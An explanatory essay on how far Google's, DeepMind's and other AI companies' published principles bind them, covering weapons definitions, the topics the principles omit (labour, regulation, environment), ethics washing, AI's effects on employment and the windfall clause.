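# Company AI principles on weapons, labour, regulation and the environment: what Google and DeepMind promised and how far it binds

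## What company AI principles are and how they differ from contracts and law

AI principles are a company's public statement of the values and limits that it says will guide its AI work. Google published its principles in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They listed work that Google would not do, including weapons and some surveillance. A survey of 18 documents later singled out Google and its laboratory DeepMind for ruling out such work. Google removed the list in February 2025. In April 2026, news outlets reported that Google had agreed to let the US military use its models for any lawful government purpose on classified networks, which are government computer systems for secret work, separate from a supplier's own.

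Google did not need anyone else's approval to make the promise or to remove it. This is normal for AI principles, but it is easy to forget because they look much like contracts and laws, which work quite differently.

### The organisations

Google belongs to Alphabet, a holding company, so anyone who buys "Google shares" is buying shares in Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind operated alongside Google's other AI group, Google Brain, until Google merged the two in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The merged group builds the Gemini models and had about 6,000 staff in 2025.

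The older arrangement still matters when reading the promises, because DeepMind made some of its own. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) catalogued AI ethics guidelines from around the world and listed DeepMind's principles and Google's as separate documents with different issuers.

The customer in most of what follows is the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Official pages mix the two names. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* has the old name in its title, but a notice above it refers readers to the "DOW Webmaster". "The Pentagon", the name of the department's headquarters, refers to the department under either name.

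### Five kinds of document

News reports often confuse AI principles with four similar kinds of document. The most important differences are who can change the text and who can act on a breach.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | The company | The company, at any time | The company's own managers; outsiders mostly through pressure |
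| Usage policy | The company | The company, usually with notice to customers | The company, by refusing or cutting off a customer |
| Frontier safety framework | The company | The company | The company, unless a statute turns the framework into a duty |
| Contract | The company and its customer | Both together, unless the terms provide otherwise | Either party, in the last resort through a court |
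| Statute | A legislature | The legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |

A company's AI principles limit what the company itself does, while its usage policy limits what customers may do with its models or cloud services. A company that promises never to build weapons can therefore still rent computing power to a firm that builds them, unless its usage policy forbids customers to do so.

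A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for in its most capable models, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, and what precautions it will take if a model has them. On its public policy site, Google presents its Frontier Safety Framework separately from its AI Principles, next to a 2026 progress report on how it applies the principles. The separation makes sense because principles concern what the company is willing to do, rather than what a model is able to do. A company could follow its framework fully and still sell an army a model that had passed every test.

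A contract lets someone outside the company go to court, but as a rule only someone who signed it. A citizen who reads a company's principles is not a party to its contract with a defence ministry and will seldom see that contract. The parties can also agree terms that override the standard usage policy, and a government can weaken that policy in other ways. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026 bars AI companies from disabling models already deployed. Companies normally enforce a usage policy by cutting off the customer, and the memorandum takes that option away when the customer is the US government.

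A statute binds a company whether or not it agreed. A company's AI principles can have limited legal effect, for instance if a public statement misleads its customers or investors, but the resulting claim would be for deception and would not give anyone a right to have the promise kept.

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, count principles and guidelines among "soft law instruments", a legal term for norms meant to steer conduct without legal force. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch labels each entry in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* by how far it binds. It lists a 2016 set of data ethics principles from the consultancy Accenture as a "Recommendation", and ADEL, a 2018 text from the French private sector, as a "Binding agreement". So a company can bind itself through such a document. Google's principles are a voluntary commitment,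 which carries no legal duty when the company makes it.

### Why the statements multiplied after 2016

Of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues found, 88% appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 of them, one more than government agencies did. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 20 firms had published principles or something similar by 2019, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents. These documents appeared as machine learning was spreading through medicine, transport and industry. Journalists and researchers were often raising worries about lost jobs, biased algorithms and malicious use, and governments had begun to convene expert committees. Firms that depended on AI had good reason to publish their own account of the ethics early.

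It is harder to establish the exact reasons. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, examined 88 documents and proposed six motives. An organisation may want to do good, gain a commercial or political advantage, plan internal changes, influence external events, look responsible, or look like a leader. To influence external events, for example, it may adopt voluntary standards so that legislators see less need for strict laws. The paper's example of such influence is a 2018 book in which Microsoft argued that regulation works best once everyone has had "sufficient time to identify and articulate key principles". Critics call the worst version of this "ethics washing", meaning talk of ethics that serves to distract from conduct or ward off regulation.

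The six motives come from reading documents and discussing them, and the paper acknowledges that it has no systematic method for telling a stated motive from a real one. One document can also serve several motives at once. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues add that a company is a set of coalitions whose members want different things, so it may have no single motive. This seems right, and it makes motive a poor guide to whether a promise will last. A sincere promise may lapse when the people who wanted it leave, and staff may take seriously a sentence that the communications department wrote for show.

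### Categorical rules and balancing tests

It is more useful to look at whether the wording sets a categorical rule or a balancing test. A categorical rule forbids a kind of act whatever its expected benefits, while a balancing test permits an act when its expected benefits sufficiently outweigh its expected harms.

Suppose one driver tells her friends that she never drives after drinking, and another says he does so only when the trip is important enough and the risk small enough. If the first driver finishes a glass of wine and picks up her keys, a friend who sees her knows at once that she is breaking her word. If the second driver does the same, a friend can't tell whether he is breaking his. To object, the friend would have to argue about how important the trip is and how large the risk is, and the driver, who wants to get home, makes those estimates himself.

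The second driver's policy of weighing each case may work better than the strict rule when a child needs a hospital and no ambulance is coming. People who defend balancing tests in technology similarly argue that nobody can list in advance every use that will turn out to be good or bad. But with a balancing test, outsiders can't catch a breach, and the people who judge a use are the ones who stand to gain from approving it.

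Google has used both categorical commitments and commitments that depend on weighing benefits against risks. The earlier version of its principles set out general objectives and then listed application areas in which Google "will not design or deploy AI". The present text of Google's *AI Principles* has no such list and instead commits the company to develop and deploy AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It gives no measure for "substantially" and doesn't specify who does the weighing. Google also promises human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which is a real standard, but international law permits many weapons. A critic of a weapons project could once check it against the list, but now has to show that Google's estimate was wrong, usually without the information that went into it.

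### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Categorical rules have their own weakness, because somebody must decide where the category ends. For AI companies, the hardest case is the lethal autonomous weapon, which is roughly a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human deciding on each attack. The term covers a drone that an operator sends over an area to find and strike people who match a stored description, but not one that a pilot steers onto its target by video link. Most of the disagreement is about weapons that fall between these two, and a lot of it depends on small differences in wording.

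The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the definition as covering a weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The test is the role of the human operator and has little to do with how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A fairly simple device could therefore meet the definition, while a very advanced model that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides, would not.

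A U.S. Senate bill uses a broader definition, covering a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on its own. Read literally, this would include a system that only identified targets and left the firing to a person. Much of what AI companies might sell to an army helps with identification, so the word "or" could determine whether a good part of the market is covered.

Government experts at the United Nations have argued over what counts as part of an autonomous weapon system. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The version the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 describes components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*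 (2026) illustrates the difference with a military weather station that may feed data to a missile battery. Under the older wording, the station was not part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, this is less clear, as it is for an analytical engine that processes sensor data and passes its output to a weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

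According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair also told delegates that the wording is based on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. This matters more to suppliers of general-purpose models than anything else in the text. Nobody designs these models as weapons, so a definition based on purpose would exclude them, but one based on capability might include them as components.

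Some of the disagreement comes from genuine confusion about terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that people use "human in the loop", "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, though some such phrases describe technical capacity and others military policy. Self-interest also plays a part, because states developing these weapons want a definition that leaves them room to continue. The treaty body hosting the talks decides by consensus, so any one of these states can block a text. Turkey accepted the September wording on the understanding that it was descriptive and created no new legal obligations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the member states extended their discussions by two years without committing to binding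 rules.

There is no settled international definition of "autonomous weapons", so a company that promises to avoid them can decide for itself what the term covers unless it states a definition. If it uses the Pentagon's definition, the meaning of its promise could change even if the wording stays the same. According to CSIS, the June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

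### When a promise changes conduct

Schiff, Biddle and colleagues hypothesised that an ethics document is more likely to achieve its purpose if it refers to specific laws, gives detail, reaches a wide audience, provides for enforcement and monitoring (preferably by outsiders), and includes plans for follow-up. The list is sensible, but a document could have all of these features and make no difference because the company never wanted to do what it ruled out. A promise not to build weapons is easy to keep while no army is asking for them. It is tested only when someone offers money for the forbidden work, and the company can then keep the promise, reinterpret it or delete it.

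## What the principles cover and what they leave out

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews AI research up to January 2023. It is organised around ten problems listed by AI2050, a research programme that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, funds with Wendy Schmidt. The survey that singled out Google and DeepMind takes up about a page of this much longer paper, under the seventh problem, responsible deployment. It compares 18 statements of AI principles and records which topics each one covers.

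Six of the statements came from governments and international bodies, such as the European Commission and UNESCO. Eight came from professional, academic and civil-society groups, including the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded. The remaining four came from the AI companies OpenAI, Meta (formerly Facebook), DeepMind and Google.

According to Leech and colleagues, the industry statements stress the benefits of AI and omit the coming shock to the labour market, the regulation of AI and environmental sustainability. Most of the documents other than Google's and DeepMind's either leave out weapons and surveillance or don't prohibit work on them. Most statements of principle are also "orphaned", with no research agenda or policy proposal attached, but the paper's supplement lists a technical agenda for each of the four companies, such as Google's guidance on responsible AI practices.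 It lists neither an agenda nor any legislation for UNESCO or the OECD.

The supplement also cites all 18 documents and, for many of them, gives the date in late November 2022 when the researchers viewed them. But the paper doesn't explain why it compares these 18. It has no codebook, the set of rules for deciding what counts as a mention, and it doesn't report how many people read each document or how often they agreed. The topic-by-topic results appear only as a chart. The findings may still be right, but readers can check them only by going back to the documents.

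The 18 documents are also very different kinds of text. The British one, the National AI Strategy, is a government plan for the whole economy, while OpenAI's is about a page long. A national plan has room for employment and regulation, so some of the difference between governments and companies probably comes from length alone.

### The four company texts

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The first of the Charter's four principles is headed "Broadly distributed benefits".

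Google also put benefits first. Its 2018 announcement opened with students who use AI sensors to predict wildfires and farmers who use AI to monitor their herds. The first of its seven principles was "Be socially beneficial", under which Google said it would proceed where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". So a balancing test already governed most of Google's AI work in 2018, alongside the list of excluded applications. A later version on Google's website dropped these examples and opened by calling the company "optimistic about the potential of AI".

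DeepMind had ten Operating Principles, six commitments and four refusals, and social benefit again came first. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that the principles defined both a "commitment to prioritising widespread benefit" and the work that DeepMind refused to do.

For Meta, the survey used a post in which Facebook presented five "pillars" of responsible AI. The supplement pairs it with Facebook's *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (2021), which describes a long-standing focus on "using AI in ways that benefit society and improve technologies for everyone". One of its examples is software that describes photos to blind people.

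The table below gives the closest that each company came to the three topics that the survey found missing.

| Company | Labour | Regulation of AI | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" | Expects to share more "safety, policy, and standards research" | Nothing |
| Facebook (Meta) | No pillar on it | Wants AI governance based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No pillar on it |
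| DeepMind | Nothing in the ten headings | Refuses work whose purpose contravenes international law | Nothing in the ten headings |
| Google | Will take into account "social and economic factors" | Will respect "legal norms in the countries where we operate" | Names environmental sciences as a field that AI could advance |

The finding on labour holds up. OpenAI comes closest to the subject, and its omission is the strangest of the four. Its stated goal is to build a machine that does most paid work better than people can, yet its Charter doesn't mention the people who do that work now. The finding on the environment also holds up, since Google mentions the environment only as something AI might help scientists study.

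The finding on regulation is weaker. Facebook argued in its post that democratic values should shape AI governance, particularly because China was pursuing AI superiority without them, and noted that it had helped develop the OECD's principles. This counts as a mention of regulation if any discussion of how states should govern AI is enough, but not if the post had to support binding rules. Without a codebook, nobody outside the project can tell which standard Leech and colleagues applied.

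### How far four documents can be generalised

None of the four documents mentions jobs, and saying so requires no statistics. But readers of the survey are likely to generalise this to AI companies as a whole, and that broader claim does need statistical support.

Suppose that a share p of all company principles mention jobs. A document picked at random then fails to mention them with probability 1 − p, and four documents picked at random all fail to with probability (1 − p)⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

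(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Finding four documents that don't mention jobs is compatible with half of all AI companies discussing jobs in their principles. If half did, a random sample of four would still contain no mention one time in 16. To bring the upper bound on that share below 10%, a researcher would need 29 documents in a row without a mention.

Even the 53% bound is tighter than the data justify, because the formula assumes a random sample and this wasn't one. The survey covers four prominent companies and leaves out others that had published principles by then, such as Microsoft and IBM. The four companies' principles are also not all independent. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe DeepMind's principles as consistent with Google's, and DeepMind's four refusals follow Google's four almost word for word. If the two count as one source, there are three independent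 documents and the bound rises to 63%.

### What larger studies counted

Larger content analyses can help show whether companies are unusual in leaving these topics out. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of the 84 guidelines they studied into eleven themes. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Sustainability appeared in 14, and solidarity, where they placed most of the discussion of the labour market, in only six. They called the neglect of sustainability "particularly problematic" because AI needs so much computing power and therefore energy.

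These figures can serve as a rough base rate. If 14 documents in 84 mention sustainability, the chance that four picked at random all omit it is (70/84)⁴, or about 48%. For solidarity the same sum gives about 74%. So four companies that say nothing about the environment or about workers look much like four documents taken from the pile with eyes closed. Their silence is real, but it is no evidence that companies are worse than anyone else. (The comparison is crude, since the 84 include company documents and solidarity is a broader idea than jobs.)

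*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares about 20 guidelines in a table with a row for each issue. Seven of them have a mark in the row for dual use (technology with both civilian and military applications), the military and an AI arms race. A mark shows only that a guideline raises the issue, whether it supports or opposes military AI. The seven marks are therefore consistent with Leech and colleagues' finding of very few prohibitions.

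The categories that researchers choose affect what they can find. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues coded 36 documents and identified eight themes, which the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises. Fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency in 94%, and the least common themes, human control of technology and the promotion of human values, in 69%. None of the eight themes is employment, military use or the environment. Some of the 36 documents may well discuss these subjects, but a count by theme doesn't show it. *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a review of 200 documents, has separate categories for labour rights and sustainability, which makes it a better model for repeating the exercise on companies alone.

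A later study by Schiff and colleagues does suggest a difference between sectors. It compared documents from companies, governments and non-governmental organisations, and found that the public and non-governmental documents covered a wider range of topics and engaged more with law and regulation. Companies concentrated on matters that affect customers and that engineers may be able to fix. Together, the studies suggest that most organisations neglected the environment, whatever their sector, while companies in particular wrote little about regulation. Regulation is also the topic on which the coding of the four company texts is most open to dispute.

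Leaving these subjects out was a choice, at least in documents long enough to cover them. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) criticises lists of principles for ignoring "hidden costs" such as energy, human labour and raw materials, but credits the European Union's expert group with acknowledging the environmental side of AI.

### Why a company might leave a topic out

A company could answer that its principles govern its products and that the labour market is a matter for governments. This fits Meta fairly well, since its pillars, as summarised in Meta's *Responsible AI*, concern how well systems perform, whether they treat users fairly, and what happens to people's data. It fits Google and OpenAI badly, because both describe benefits to the whole of society. Google's principles anticipate "transformative impacts" in fields including transportation and manufacturing, and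 it's hard to see why principles that cover AI's benefits to manufacturing should leave out manufacturing jobs.

OpenAI has since shown that a company's principles can cover the economy. In April 2026 its chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which predicts that what people can do with AI will "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) read the statement as a move away from AGI and towards getting the technology into wide use. One of its five principles is "Universal Prosperity", and eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* reports that it calls on governments to develop new economic models. That passage gives the task to governments rather than to OpenAI.

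Companies may also deal with the missing topics in other documents, so the survey is probably somewhat unfair to them. Facebook's *Responsible innovation* describes a separate framework of ten "dimensions", including economic security and environmental sustainability, which teams use to set their own principles and to plan. DeepMind (2017) announced a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, with principles it had developed with outside academics. The first, according to Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit*, was to develop AI that serves "the global social and environmental good". OpenAI was publishing plans for research on the economic effects of its models by March 2022, several months before Leech and colleagues viewed its Charter.

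Another document can mention a topic without promising anything about it. Listing "environmental sustainability" as one of ten dimensions doesn't commit Facebook to use less electricity or even to publish how much it uses. Before accepting that a topic was left out of the principles because another document covers it, one would want to find a commitment there at least as specific as those in the principles. That isn't an unreasonable standard, since Google's principles contained some specific commitments.

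Critics prefer to explain the three missing topics by commercial interest. On this explanation, companies stay silent where a promise would cost money or invite a law, and all three topics fit that description. The survey offers a little support, because it found that governments say too little about geopolitics and international cooperation, where their own behaviour is in question. Perhaps everyone who writes principles avoids subjects that might implicate them. But commercial interest alone can't explain why Google gave up weapons work in 2018, when there was money in it. A complete explanation also has to include something like the staff protests.

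Lawyers may have influenced this too. If a company promises to protect jobs and then dismisses 5,000 people, a lawyer suing it can quote the promise. Legal caution would also explain much of the hedging in the texts, such as Google's "we will strive to" and "we will seek to avoid", but not the unqualified "we will not" in the same document, which any cautious lawyer would have tried to soften.

Finally, sustainability may be missing because nobody thought of it. Jobin and colleagues suggested in 2019 that it might be "flying under the radar" of the whole debate, and a company that modelled its principles on other people's would have repeated the same gaps.

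Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- Internal drafts would be the most direct. If a paragraph on energy use was in the draft and then disappeared, oversight is ruled out, and the comments in the margin might show whether a lawyer or a sales team objected.
- A company's filings for investors, where the law requires it to disclose material risks, would also help. If it warned shareholders about new regulation or the price of electricity in the same year that its principles ignored both, it plainly knew about them.
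- Successive versions of one company's principles could test commercial interest. That explanation predicts that commitments will weaken as the business they restrict becomes more valuable, whereas the oversight explanation predicts that missing topics will appear once the public starts to argue about them.

None of the studies above used evidence of this kind. They counted the topics that appear in the documents, which can't show why a topic is missing.

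The texts share a view of harm that may explain more than any of the motives. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* says AI can bring extraordinary benefits but could have negative impacts "unless it's developed and deployed responsibly". Google's *Our AI Principles* similarly calls for an approach that is "both bold and responsible". On this view, harm comes from building or using AI badly. Biased decisions, leaked data and accidents all fit that description, and a company can promise to work on every one of them without limiting how much AI it sells.

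Job losses and energy use don't fit, because they grow when the product works and sells. A system that does an accountant's job flawlessly can put the accountant out of work. Leech and colleagues note that most of the carbon emissions from AI may come from using models rather than training them, in which case emissions would rise with every new customer. A company can't remove these harms by being more careful. It would have to sell less, pay for the damage or accept rules that required one or the other.

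*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* asks whether statements of principle ever question the use of AI in the first place, or simply assume it. Google and DeepMind did question it in their lists of refused work, which were unusual largely because they ruled out whole applications however well the technology performed.

### The charge of ethics washing

These omissions can support a charge of ethics washing. The charge is that a company lists the harms its engineers can reduce, leaves out those that would need a law or cost it sales, and shows the list to legislators as a sign that the industry is taking care of things. This can work even if everything on the list is true. Leech and colleagues found that statements of principle generally lack specific mechanisms to ensure that anyone respects them, which makes the problem worse.

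Leech and colleagues illustrate the gap between words and conduct with China, where a state committee published AI principles with the stated aim of avoiding bias and discrimination while the state was using AI in human rights abuses. They propose looking at what researchers produce. By the figures they cite, China published twice as much AI research as the United States, but accounted for 1% of the world's research on social bias in AI, against 48% for the United States. It also produced 58% of the leading research on one object recognition method important for automated surveillance, against 11% for the United States. They concede that publication rates don't rule out responsible use. Companies could be assessed in a similar way, for instance by comparing what a company spends on the problems its principles name with its other spending, but the paper has no such figures.

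The best reply to the charge is that nothing a company writes could ever count in its favour if silence about a topic is treated as concealment and a statement about it as washing. Even an insincere promise gives employees a text to quote to their managers and journalists something to compare with the next contract. If Google had only wanted to look good, vaguer language would have been safer.

There is some evidence that principles can change what a company does. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report that before DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, an internal committee reviewed the project and the company consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. DeepMind had at first considered withholding low-confidence predictions. The specialists persuaded it to publish them with clear confidence scores, because biologists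 need to know which predictions to trust.

This is DeepMind's own account of one of its proudest achievements, so it warrants some scepticism. It is also an easy case, because the advice was to release more, the release made the company look generous, and no customer was offering money for the opposite decision. It shows that a review can improve a project everyone already wants to go ahead with, but it is far from showing that principles can stop one.

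On balance, the reply rebuts the claim that all company principles are washing, but it helps companies only on the subjects their principles cover. When Google dropped its exclusion of weapons, critics could compare the old sentence with the new text and ask for an explanation. An employee who objects to a new data centre's electricity use, or to a product designed to replace call-centre staff, has no such sentence to quote from the four company texts in the survey.

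## Job losses: what companies say outside their principles

The company principles in which Leech and colleagues found nothing about job losses all date from 2022 or earlier. AI companies have since begun to sell agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step office tasks on their own. The companies' chief executives now often talk about jobs, but most of the companies' principles still don't mention the subject.

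Google and OpenAI have both rewritten their principles since the survey. Microsoft has kept the six listed in its *Responsible AI*, and still calls them its "north star" in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Amazon's cloud business has eight "dimensions", set out in Amazon's *Responsible AI*. Meta has kept the five pillars that Facebook (2021) announced. Anthropic has published a long document on how its Claude models should behave, but the closest thing to principles for the company itself is *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay on why it builds AI.

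| Company | Nearest it comes to displaced workers |
|---|---|
| Google | AI that "drives economic progress; and improves lives" |
| OpenAI | "our governments may need to consider new economic models" |
| Microsoft | AI should allocate "opportunities, resources, and information" fairly |
| Meta | A team helps product developers look for "individual and societal risks" |
| Amazon | "Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders" |
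| Anthropic | Names employment among the things that rapid AI progress would disrupt |

Only Anthropic mentions employment, in a warning that commits it to nothing. Microsoft promises fairness to "the humans who use" its systems, which excludes a payroll clerk whose employer replaces her with a Microsoft agent. Such a worker might count as one of Amazon's stakeholders, but Amazon could "consider" the impact on her and still go ahead.

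Altman leaves the new economic models to governments, and in the same sentence gives OpenAI the job of building huge amounts of AI infrastructure, which it already planned to do.

### What has happened to employment so far

Two large studies from 2025 found different effects of AI on work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records of millions of workers from the US payroll company ADP. It compared occupations whose tasks AI can do, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, and adjusted for changes that affected each firm as a whole. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market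 Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Both results can be true, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without changing the pay of its existing staff. But the Danish data end in 2024 and the American data in 2025, so neither study measures the effect of the agents that companies sell now.

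The heads of two AI companies have become less gloomy about job losses. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "delighted" to have been wrong about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once warned that AI could eliminate half of such jobs. He now argues that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive.

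This is possible, but when each worker produces ten times as much, ten jobs survive only if customers want ten times the output. That could happen in software, where most companies have a long list of things they would like built. It's hard to imagine in payroll, because each employee needs paying only once a month, however cheap it becomes to process their pay.

### Research, policy papers and a union agreement

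Outside their principles, the companies say a lot about work, some of it useful. Anthropic's Economic Index, started in February 2025, sorts anonymised conversations with Claude using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In the first report, people used Claude to help them with a task in 57% of cases and handed the task over to it in 43%. Economists can use this data to decide where to look for job losses, but not to count them, because the conversations don't show whether anyone was later dismissed.

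Anthropic added an Economic Futures Program in June 2025, with research grants of up to $50,000 and policy events. That October it listed measures for governments to consider, including retraining subsidies and taxes on AI use. Anthropic therefore supplies data and some research money but leaves the expensive measures to governments, and it could stop supplying the data at any time.

OpenAI leans further towards advice. Its April 2026 paper on industrial policy proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI's returns, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June starts from the same five principles as Altman's statement. OpenAI introduces that statement elsewhere by acknowledging that AI could "reshape how people work". A wealth fund might do more for displaced workers than anything a company could arrange alone,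 but a legislature would have to create it, and until then the proposal costs OpenAI nothing.

In December 2023 Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. Microsoft promised to share information with union leaders about where AI is heading and to take workers' views into account when developing it, and the two agreed to press governments for policies on skills. They also agreed a framework under which Microsoft stays neutral when its workers try to unionise. None of this protects a particular job, least of all at the companies that buy Microsoft's products. But the federation knows what information it has received and can complain if Microsoft stops sharing it, whereas nobody is in that position with Microsoft's six principles.

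The Partnership on AI, whose founders included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, published *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* in 2023. The guidelines include a method for estimating how a product will affect jobs, and they recommend practices for the companies that make AI and the employers that use it. Members don't have to follow the guidelines, but a company could add labour to its principles with one sentence promising to apply the method to every major product and publish the result.

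### Meta's forecast and its training scheme

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has gone further than the others in predicting a good outcome. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he said Meta differed from rivals who want to automate "all valuable work" and leave humanity on "a dole of its output". Futurism suspected him of trying to have it both ways. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicted "more employment over time rather than less".

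He argues that because computing power is limited, every hour a machine spends on bookkeeping is an hour it can't spend inventing a drug. If inventing drugs is worth much more, machines will do that and people will do the bookkeeping, even if machines could do it better. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is why a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one.

The argument is sound, but it gives more reason to expect that work will survive than that wages will hold up. An employer won't pay a bookkeeper more than it would cost to buy the computing power that does the same work. If that cost falls to a dollar a day, she can't hope to earn more than a dollar a day. The industry is trying hard to lower that cost. Zuckerberg promises users the lowest possible price for computing power, and Altman wants to drive the cost of AI infrastructure "way down".

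Zuckerberg accepts that people could face a difficult period if automation outpaces their ability to learn new skills. Meta's answer is a training scheme, America's Workforce Academy, to which it committed $115 million (Fore, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*). The course for data centre technicians is free and takes five weeks, and Meta guarantees graduates a job at one of its sites. This is probably the firmest commitment to workers by any of the six companies, because a graduate who gets no job offer knows at once that Meta has broken it.

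The academy is also a way of recruiting. Zuckerberg points out that there aren't enough electricians and construction workers to build the data centres, so Meta would need to train people even if AI displaced nobody. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* reports a further $1 billion fund for communities near data centres, which covers electricity costs and worker training, and puts Meta's 2026 capital budget at roughly $145 billion. The academy's $115 million is about 0.08% of that budget. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, noted that Meta was meanwhile laying off its own staff in connection with its AI plans. In the part of his essay about jobs, Zuckerberg asks governments for nothing and offers office workers no help beyond an AI tutor.

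### What a single company could promise

A company could defend its silence by pointing out that no firm controls how many people have jobs. Employment depends on interest rates, consumer spending and how thousands of employers use the software they buy. If OpenAI refused to sell an agent that does bookkeeping, employers could buy one from Google. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues make a similar point about the harms of AI in general. Many come from a large number of systems acting together over time, and the engineers, managers and ethicists involved can each think the problem is someone else's. The company could neither keep nor check a promise that "our AI will not reduce employment".

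This seems right about total employment, and it ought to make companies more cautious about forecasting it. But it doesn't follow that a company has nothing to promise. A factory that shares a river with six others can limit what it discharges and publish the figures, even though it can't promise clean water.

AI companies usually know what a new model can do some time before they release it. They could promise to publish, before each release, how well the model does the main tasks of the occupations it is likely to affect, which would give workers, unions and colleges some notice. They could promise to publish data on how customers use the model after release, which Anthropic already does without having promised to. They could also pledge a fixed share of revenue for retraining, instead of a one-off sum they choose themselves.

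Competition is a fair objection to the last of these, because a company that gives 2% of its revenue to retraining has less to spend on computing power than a rival that gives nothing. The objection is much weaker against notice and data, which are cheap, and weaker too against a promise that costs almost nothing until the company has beaten its rivals.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which OpenAI helped fund, sets out a promise of this kind. AI companies would sign a contract now to give away part of any extremely large profits they earn later. The contract would be with the organisations that distribute the money, so, unlike a set of principles, it would give an outsider something to enforce. The money could pay for retraining or support people whom no employer needs any more. Support may matter more, since O'Keefe and colleagues worry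 that technology could move so fast that new skills are out of date by the time workers have learned them.

The amount a company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer it as an illustration and expect a final version to differ.

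| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The first band ends at $268 billion and the second at $2.68 trillion, so the company owes:

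- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of the company's profit.

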